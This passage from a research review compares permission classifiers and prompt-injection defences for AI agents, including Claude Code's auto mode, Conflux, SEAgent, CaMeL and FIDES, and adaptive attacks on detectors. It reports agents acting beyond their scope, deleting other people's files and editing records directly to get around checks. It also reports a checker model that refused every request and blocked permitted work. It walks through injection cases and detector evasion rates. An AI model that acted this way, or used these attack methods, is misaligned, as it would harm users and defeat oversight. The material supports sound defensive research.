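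Consent has to cover what the action does and what it affects. If Maria tells her assistant to tidy up her calendar, she has probably agreed to let it remove duplicate entries, but she has not agreed to let it cancel an unconfirmed meeting, even though this would also make the calendar tidier. A person might hesitate and ask her before cancelling it.

Anthropic's current documentation makes some of the classifier's block rules absolute, so the user's wishes don't affect them. Users can override the others with a message that directly and specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. By August, the absolute rules covered sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier can't misjudge consent under an absolute rule because it doesn't have to consider whether the user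 consented. Users who want to take an action that these rules block have to run it themselves or leave auto mode.

The emphasis on the user's message also makes that message very powerful. *Ajar* (2026) put instructions for particular tool calls in the system prompt and recorded whether auto mode allowed each call. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This is largely how a consent rule should work, since the user had specifically asked for the action. But it protects users only if nobody else can write in their place. If a harness presented outside text as the user's message, auto mode would treat an attacker's instruction as the user's consent.

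### Ambiguous requests

An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. The requests ranged from naming one item to asking the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" connected with a range of tickets. Each request had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to change, and similar items it had to leave alone.

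The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 targeted items outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of them. It also blocked 22 (19.8%) of the 111 permitted actions. Claude Opus labelled which actions were permitted, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

One reason for the high miss rate is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never checked. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files there. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record directly, and 51 of these edits were outside the permitted list. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

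The choice of cases matters more, because the measured rates depend on how hard the cases are. Anthropic tested 52 actions that someone had considered excessive, whereas AmPermBench placed permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side. Ji and colleagues intended AmPermBench as a stress test and warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%.

The classifier also seemed to respond more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had allowed it. It missed 74.7% of out-of-scope actions on live systems and 88.1% on test systems, but its false-positive rate was also higher on live systems, at 34.8% versus 9.2%. Much of the difference in missed actions therefore came from blocking more actions overall.

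A retest in November 2026 gave a better explanation for the misses. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same requests. Of the out-of-scope actions that reached each product's checker, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%).

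Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files to delete. The benchmark's answer allowed only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files as well, and the checker approved the action.

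Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the checker judged the original requests again and gave different answers for some of the same 24 actions. In a third round, it missed 10 of the 24. The percentages for Claude Code are therefore rough, but stating the rule has a much larger effect than this variation.

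Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

The requests explain only some of the misses. Under Claude Code's rules, the classifier should block changes to shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create, and should treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. A careful colleague who noticed another person's name on the files would ask before deleting them. The classifier may be unable to notice the name, because it may appear only in a tool result that the classifier doesn't see.

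Hiding tool results can make checkers miss out-of-scope actions. In one test across nine models, with the rules stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they saw only the job's number, and 4% when they also saw the tool results. The test contained no injections, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to hide tool results from its classifier. As a compromise, the harness could look up a few facts itself and pass them to the checker. Anthropic has moved in this direction by telling the classifier whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

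Codex's checker also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user's request supports an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

The added rules affected the agents most. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the rules in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the checkers had nothing to catch. However, the rules were complete and correct because the researchers had taken them from the benchmark's answers. Real users often don't think of a restriction until an agent has ignored it, so an agent also needs to ask when a request could cover things that belong to someone else.

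### Would a person do better?

People have an advantage as reviewers because they may know what they meant by an ambiguous instruction, but this helps only if they read the permission request. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in 1,000 were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read some kinds of request much more closely than others.

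Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands.

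The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' refusals would have stopped only six commands that the classifier missed, raising the total from 937 to 943. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

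The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence about how a careful engineer would perform. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have paid less attention than they would have to their own work. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so the study compares only one kind of error, approving dangerous commands. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a person's knowledge of their own intent would matter more for ambiguous requests like those in AmPermBench.

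Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

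Commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is easier when they aren't also reviewing hundreds of harmless commands, though the testers' results suggest that even a rare request needs to look different from the routine ones.

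### Tests with deliberate attacks

Overeager agents don't try to deceive the classifier, so Anthropic also had outside companies attack it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded and withheld others. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

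Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. But attempts at the same scenario are likely to end the same way, and if they always did, the limit would be about 5%.

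The result is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works by itself. With all permission checks switched off, the attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. The effect of a checker was easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to auto mode. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past the classifier later that month, though not through a prompt injection in the usual sense.

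## Tracing who influenced an action

An action classifier that reads only the request and the tool calls can't determine who supplied the account number for a payment. If the harness also recorded who wrote each piece of text the agent read, a program could check each writer's permissions before the payment went through. Causal tests estimate whether outside text led to an action, without needing a record of who wrote the text. A provenance check instead assumes that anything the agent has read may have influenced the action. It doesn't look for hostile wording, because unsafe behaviour can arise from influence and not only from content, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says.

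### Ava's request and Ben's report

Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published in November 2026, turns their definition of escalation into a rule. Before an action runs, a program outside the model collects the set X of everyone who wrote something the agent has read during the run, or who supplied an argument that matters to the action. The program allows action a only if

P(u, a) is true for every u in X

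where P(u, a) means that person u may perform a. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a second set for the agent. The model proposes actions but has no say in whether they go ahead.

Take Ava's request to update a customer's record with the status in Ben's report. At first, X contains only Ava. When the agent opens the report, Ben joins her. Suppose the agent then also opens an email from the customer. Ava may update records, issue refunds and close accounts, Ben may do only the first two, and customers may only close their own accounts. (These permissions are invented.)

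| What the agent has read | People in X | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ava's request | Ava | Update the record, issue a refund, close the account |
| Ben's report as well | Ava and Ben | Update the record, issue a refund |
| The customer's email as well | Ava, Ben and the customer | Nothing on this list |

Reading more can only shorten the list. Let Allowed(X) be the actions that everyone in X may perform. If Y contains everyone in X, and perhaps other people, then

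Allowed(Y) ⊆ Allowed(X)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Any action in Allowed(Y) has the permission of everyone in Y. That includes everyone in X, so the action is in Allowed(X) too. An attacker who gets text in front of the agent can therefore take options away from it but never add one. Taking options away can be a nuisance in itself, since here any customer can stop the agent from updating a record by sending an email. The agent could have avoided this by making the update before it opened the email, and Conflux includes a method for planning the order of reading.

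The rule also applies to credentials that an agent finds. Maria's assistant used the backup program's token to export every room booking. Because Maria had influenced the export, Conflux would have checked her permission. She may see only her own meetings, so the export would have failed the check even though the token was valid.

### Why reading the text is not enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a detector needs authorship records by comparing two runs with identical text. Suppose Ben, who has permission to update the record, wrote the text in one run, and a stranger without that permission wrote it in the other. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same input must allow both updates or block both. The proof also covers detectors that use the model's activations or explanations, since neither depends on who wrote the text.

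A detector could still guarantee safety by blocking everything, but then the agent would be useless. Deciding partly at random doesn't help either. If a detector blocks this input with probability q, it raises a false alarm in Ben's run with probability q and fails to block the stranger's run with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates for this pair of runs always add up to 100%.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which an attacker writes exactly what a colleague would have written. Most attackers don't, which is why filters can have low average error rates. But an attacker could realistically do this in a notice that a supplier has a new bank account.

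A companion result is that names and permissions alone can't determine which action is useful. If Maria is allowed to cancel either Tuesday's meeting or Thursday's, something that understands her request, normally the model, still has to choose which one to cancel.

### The five assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that if five assumptions hold, no action covered by the rule is an escalation under their definition. An organisation's protection depends on how closely it can meet those assumptions.

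Complete mediation means that every such action passes through the check. An agent that can write and run its own programs may be able to bypass the check by calling a service directly. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental tracker for GitHub's Copilot command-line agent that doesn't yet cover all of the agent's tools. Tracking rarely covers everything, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) points out that a guarantee of this kind "holds only where the tracking reaches".

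Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate provenance the assumption most open to dispute. The record has to name everyone who influenced the action, and copying makes this difficult. If Ava pastes a stranger's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the stranger is missing from X. The agent may then follow the stranger's instruction with Ava's authority. Conflux therefore assumes that each document's record includes every author of its sources. Software can enforce this when people copy text within a system it controls, but not when Ava retypes a paragraph from a letter.

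*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so a tracker that looks for matching words can't follow the text's influence. Text can also stay in an agent's memory and influence a later task. Conflux doesn't need to match words, because it attributes whatever an agent produces to every author of anything that went into the run. As a result, lists of authors grow quickly, and each added author can rule out more actions.

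Someone can also influence an agent without writing anything it reads. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, an attacker controls a gateway that relays messages. The attacker forwards a genuine message from a trusted colleague but withholds a second message that contradicts it. The record correctly lists the colleague as the author of everything the agent read, even though the attacker determined what the agent did. The record can also list the wrong person. In Google's repository, the comment that could start the privileged agent came from a trusted collaborator's account, but a stranger could have shaped its wording.

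Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof covers the rule but not conformance, meaning that their software actually applies the rule. They did search artificial models of the defence for violations, letting the simulated agent propose anything its interface permitted. In five small configurations, the search covered every reachable state and found no violations. These configurations had two or three people and at most six kinds of action, far fewer than an office has.

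The check also has to use current permissions. If Ben loses his permission at three o'clock, an approval from five minutes earlier should no longer count. Conflux issues a certificate for each approved action, tied to the people in X and the current version of the permissions, and checks it again just before the action runs. Permissions must not change between this second check and the action. The certificates carry no secret key, so a compromised program that could rewrite both the certificate and the action would get past the check.

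Finally, X must be known and must not be empty. If the agent reads even one document with no recorded author, Conflux treats the whole set as unknown and blocks the action. If X were empty, the condition that everyone in X has permission would be trivially true, and the rule would allow any action. Offices have many documents with no reliable record of who wrote them, such as scanned letters and old shared files, so an organisation that turned on this check without preparing its records could expect many blocked actions.

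Even when all five hold, the theorem doesn't cover messages. Conflux separately checks who may see a message's content and who has agreed to its release. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say they haven't proved anything about data theft. Stopping Maria's assistant from forwarding a rival's quotation would probably depend on those separate checks.

There is almost no experimental evidence so far. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran Conflux on AgentDojo with small models, but in the available runs the agent only looked things up and changed nothing. Because it attempted no actions that could exceed its authority, these runs don't establish whether Conflux stops attacks in practice or how often it interferes with legitimate work.

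### SEAgent's map of a run

SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, has been through more testing. It also follows information through a run, but it uses labels instead of the names of authors:

1. Before the agents start work, someone labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, and whether its output may be private or contain hostile text.
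2. During a run, SEAgent draws a graph in which users, agents, tools and databases are points. It adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another.
3. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for paths that match a list of rules, and blocks the call or asks the user if it finds one.
4. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unchecked outside content to a tool that can write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks any path from an agent labeled "unfiltered", meaning nobody has vetted it, to a sensitive tool. This second rule covers the confused deputy in the smart home, where a third-party search agent with that label got the lock agent to open the door. The lock agent is trustworthy and makes the final call itself, but the rule still blocks the call because the path leads back to the search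 agent.

Ji and colleagues showed this last defence only in a worked example because they had no large benchmark for it. They tested SEAgent against prompt injection on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. With SEAgent, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on both. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time without a defence and 0.8% of the time with IsolateGPT, an older defence that isolates tools from one another.

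False alarms were measured on API-Bank, a different benchmark with no attacks. SEAgent blocked none of the harmless tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% (two tasks) of those that needed three or more. In both blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment.

The attack and false alarm rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show whether an organisation would get both at once. A defence that refused every sensitive action after the agent had read outside text would also have a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and Ji and colleagues don't report how many of AgentDojo's harmless tasks SEAgent completed. Maria's meeting would be a hard case because her assistant reads a supplier's email and then sends an invitation. Sending email is moderately sensitive under Ji and colleagues' criteria, so the rule against outside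 content would block the invitation unless the administrator had marked incoming email as trusted.

Labels can also be wrong. When a language model and human annotators labelled InjecAgent's tools separately, they agreed closely overall but less well on sensitivity, where Cohen's κ was 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The model gave a web-browsing tool low sensitivity, although the tool could lead a user to a phishing page. When a label is too low, the rules that a correct label would trigger don't apply, so Ji and colleagues have a person review the model's labels.

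SEAgent assumes that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. This suits rules that trace a path from an untrusted source, but no such source influenced the agent that logged in with the heating installer's password. No rule would match, so SEAgent would allow the login by default. It might do slightly better with the exported bookings, because one of its rules blocks any email sent after the agent has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. If the export tool had been labelled as returning such data, the rule would have stopped the assistant's email to the caterer, but the assistant had already put the file on a public site a minute earlier.

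### CaMeL and FIDES

Two defences from 2025 go further and keep outside text away from the model that makes the decisions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, CaMeL, in which a privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program containing every tool call the task will need. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts values from it. An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, but if the program contains branches, outside text can affect which ones the agent follows.

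Outside text can also change the value of an argument, which is how Ji and colleagues got past CaMeL in their test with the daughter's ID. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and can enforce policies on it, but someone has to write a policy for that argument.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, which appears when one CaMeL agent hands work to another. In their test, a coordinating agent obtained information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents treated as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

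The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request into a trusted instruction and a set of values that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. The labels can also be sets of possible writers, which combine in the same way as the names in Conflux. FIDES stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the model reads a variable's contents, the rest of its run is treated as untrusted, and a policy can then block actions with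 serious consequences.

The planning model can also ask a question of a separate model that has no tools, and restrict the answer to yes or no. The attacker then controls at most one bit of information, which is too little to carry an instruction. That bit may still do damage if the question is whether a manager has approved an invoice.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, none succeeded, after Costa and colleagues discounted a few cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. They had also marked as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark places attacks. An administrator wouldn't know where attacks will appear, and would have to mark more fields as untrusted or risk missing an attack. FIDES tracks only the data itself, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls may still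 infer a little about the private material it has read.

The four defences treat Ben's report differently. The table assumes that nobody has marked the report as trusted and that updating a record is a sensitive action:

| Defence | The report supplies the new status | The report tells the agent to update the record |
|---|---|---|
| Conflux | Allowed if Ava and Ben may both update it | Allowed if Ava and Ben may both update it |
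| SEAgent | Blocked if the report counts as unchecked outside content | Blocked on the same condition |
| CaMeL | Allowed, unless a policy forbids such a value | Impossible, unless the plan already included the update |
| FIDES | Allowed, if the policy accepts an untrusted value there | Blocked once the planning model has read the report |

Only Conflux takes into account what Ben himself is permitted to do. This makes it more permissive than the others when a trusted colleague writes the instructions, and stricter than CaMeL when someone without permission supplies a single value.

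### The cost in blocked work

Costa and colleagues measured how many harmless AgentDojo tasks an agent running on GPT-4o completed:

| Kind of task | No policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding text in variables restores much of the task performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies block little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. A better model reduces that problem, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. No model can complete the banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, because the policies are designed to block them.

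CaMeL shows a similar pattern. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 22 percentage points across five models, but by 13 for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another three points on average.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons set an agent working alone against one for which they assume a person approves every action, so they counted approvals instead. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES. PRUDENTIA did better because it gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the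 model can plan around them.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, the same endorsement allows that one too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would notice and stop an attack, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Asking fewer questions should help people pay attention, but each answer matters more because it can approve several jobs at once.

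For Conflux, the only figures on blocked work come from 351 artificial cases that involved no language model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording influence:

| Who goes on the record | Average number of names | Secure tasks blocked | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.0 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who could have edited the material | 8.6 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
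| Only those who did contribute | 3.1 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Many document systems record who has permission to edit a file but don't reliably record who wrote each sentence. An organisation using such a system is closer to the second row, where 17% of secure tasks are blocked. Better records bring this to zero, but a task counts as secure only if the agent can complete it without an escalation. Maria's invitation depends on a supplier who isn't allowed to send invitations from her account, so it wouldn't be among the 208 secure tasks, and blocking it wouldn't count as an error.

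Hardy's compiler shows how the rule can block an action that everyone wants. Conflux would have protected the billing file, because the user who named it had no right to write there. But it would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics in STAT, because they depended on the user's program and the user had no right to write to STAT either. Tymshare would have needed a way to declare this influence harmless. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave for future work the question of when software may safely drop someone from X.

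Developers are already giving up some of the guarantee for convenience. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES trusts any tool that the developer forgets to label, whereas Conflux treats unknown authors as untrusted. Fewer harmless actions fail under FIDES's default, but an unlabelled email tool would let an attacker's words in as trusted text. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter. It also lists as a limitation that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it.

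### When everyone has permission

The accounts clerk arranged a payment by hiding an instruction in a shared document that a colleague's agent read. Conflux would allow the payment because the clerk and the colleague are both authorized to approve payments. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt exclude such misuse from what Conflux is meant to prevent. The clerk gains no new authority, but the clerk's role is hidden because the payment appears to come from the colleague's agent.

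A thief who takes over the clerk's account gets the same power, since the record will list the clerk as the author. With coarser labels, more people could do this. In the version of GitHub's tools that Microsoft describes, everything from a private repository counts as trusted, so any colleague who can write there could plant an instruction that the system would trust. Conflux would at least check whether that colleague is allowed to perform the action.

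CaMeL might prevent the clerk's payment in a different way, because a plan for summarising a document would not include a payment. An action classifier might block it for the same reason. If neither is in place, the provenance record can still show an auditor that the agent had read the clerk's document before it approved the payment, whereas an ordinary payment log would list only the colleague.

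## How detectors fare against attackers who adapt

A learned detector is any filter, guardrail or action classifier that relies on a trained model. Its output depends on the text it is given, so an attacker can keep changing that text until the output changes. Rewording an email does not change the result of a provenance check, which depends only on who wrote what.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

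Most published error rates for detectors come from fixed tests, in which researchers collect a set of attacks, run them and count the successes. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "defense-adaptive" attacker, who knows how the defence works, from an "iterative-adaptive" one, who attacks the target repeatedly and learns from the results. The same attacker may be both.

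The two kinds of test measure different things. Let s_i(a) be 1 if attack a achieves its goal in scenario i, and 0 if it doesn't. With n scenarios, a fixed test of attack a_0 measures

F = (s_1(a_0) + … + s_n(a_0)) / n

An adaptive attacker with k tries per scenario needs only one of them to work, so the success rate is

A_k = (m_1 + … + m_n) / n

where m_i is 1 if any of the k tries in scenario i succeeds. A_k can rise as k grows but never falls. F puts no upper limit on it. Suppose a filter recognises the exact wording of a benchmark's attacks and nothing else. Its F is 0%, yet an attacker who rephrases might succeed in every scenario.

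When fixed attacks rarely succeed against an agent with a detector, the detector may not be the reason. In their AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues found that a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The success rate would also have been close to zero with a useless detector added.

Developers often test their own detectors against adaptive attacks, as the developers of PromptArmor, PIShield and the causal methods did, but these tests can be too weak. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020, image recognition researchers broke 13 defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

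### Twelve defences in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known adaptive test of language-model defences. It covered 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

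Four of the defences were detectors that screen an agent's input: ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. An automated search had up to 800 tries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. These are the results for an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Detector | Success rate, fixed attack | Success rate, adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
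|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard did best against the search and had looked perfect against the fixed attack. The detectors raised the median number of tries the attacker needed from about 13 to between 21 and 46, but a program can make that many tries quickly. The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

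Nasr and colleagues explain that many of the successful injections weren't obviously harmful or clearly meant to override the user's request. Out of context, they resembled ordinary text, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also raise many more false alarms. Suppose an injected note reads so much like an office memo that a detector gives it a score of 0.3, and that 10% of harmless emails score higher. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the note would also flag 98 of the 980 harmless emails that Maria's office receives in a month.

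With either ProtectAI's classifier or PIGuard at its existing settings, the agent completed only 39% of harmless tasks, about half as many as without a detector. PIGuard had flagged just 0.7% of harmless passages in the tests of PIShield, but those tests used different material, and false alarms add up over a task. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep the small amount of robustness they showed if they were tuned to a tolerable false-positive rate.

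The search had access to each detector's confidence score and whether it had raised an alarm, information that real attackers often lack. AutoDojo's attacker saw only whether an attack had succeeded, did not know which defence was in use, and had six rounds of revision. The success rate on GPT-4o-mini still rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI's classifier, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. These rates are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, so an adaptive success rate depends on the agent, the attacker and the attacker's budget as well as the defence.

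Human attackers were also effective in a contest that drew more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, because many people worked on each scenario while the search ran once. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75% of them.

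Defences that depend on a secret or a second run fared no better. DataSentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key, failed in every case. MELON, an early relative of the causal tests, runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. These figures don't apply directly to CausalArmor, AttriGuard and AgentSentry, which make different comparisons, but they are a reason for outside tests of all three.

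### The strongest models in late 2026

Models have since become much harder to mislead, even without a separate detector. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that the older fixed benchmarks had stopped being informative by mid-2025 because their attacks no longer worked on leading models. Attacks from a large public contest now also rarely work on newer models, with fewer than 1% succeeding when researchers reuse them against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

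The people in that contest adapted their attacks to the models they faced. Those attacks become a fixed test when someone reruns them on a newer model, so Kurakin and colleagues built a new adaptive attacker and 100 new scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent also record a set of health readings. The attacker could try up to 320 times per scenario, and succeeded only if the agent called the tool the attacker intended with almost exactly the intended arguments.

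| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, 150 tries | Scenarios resisted, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The 66% is the share of the 100 scenarios in which the attacker found no working injection. The attacker found at least one in the other 34, but a single attempt would succeed far less often. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested, which did not include the latest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

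Two design choices limit how far the figures apply to products. Google switched off the defences that normally protect its Gemini models, including safety classifiers, so the test measured what the models could resist unaided. Kurakin and colleagues also deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals, because a model may refuse to leak a password out of general caution even after it has accepted an outsider's instruction. When the goal is harmless, the model can resist only by ignoring the instruction. The same model might resist a larger share of attacks that aim at theft. But several harmless-looking steps can combine to cause harm, so obeying a stranger about health readings is still a weakness.

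A smaller test left the outside defences on. A modified version of the attacker, running on the weaker GLM-5.3, was tested against Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with harmful goals. It succeeded in 6 of them within 25 tries. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The defences may not be the reason this rate is so far below the 99% in the main test, because the attacker, the goals and the number of tries also differed.

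### A check that held, and what it checked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations under prolonged attack. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They put three secrets, such as an access token, in the standing instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. An automated attacker posing as the user then tried to extract the secrets ten times per round.

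| Configuration | First round with a severe leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Patterns and a language model screen the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end | 277 |
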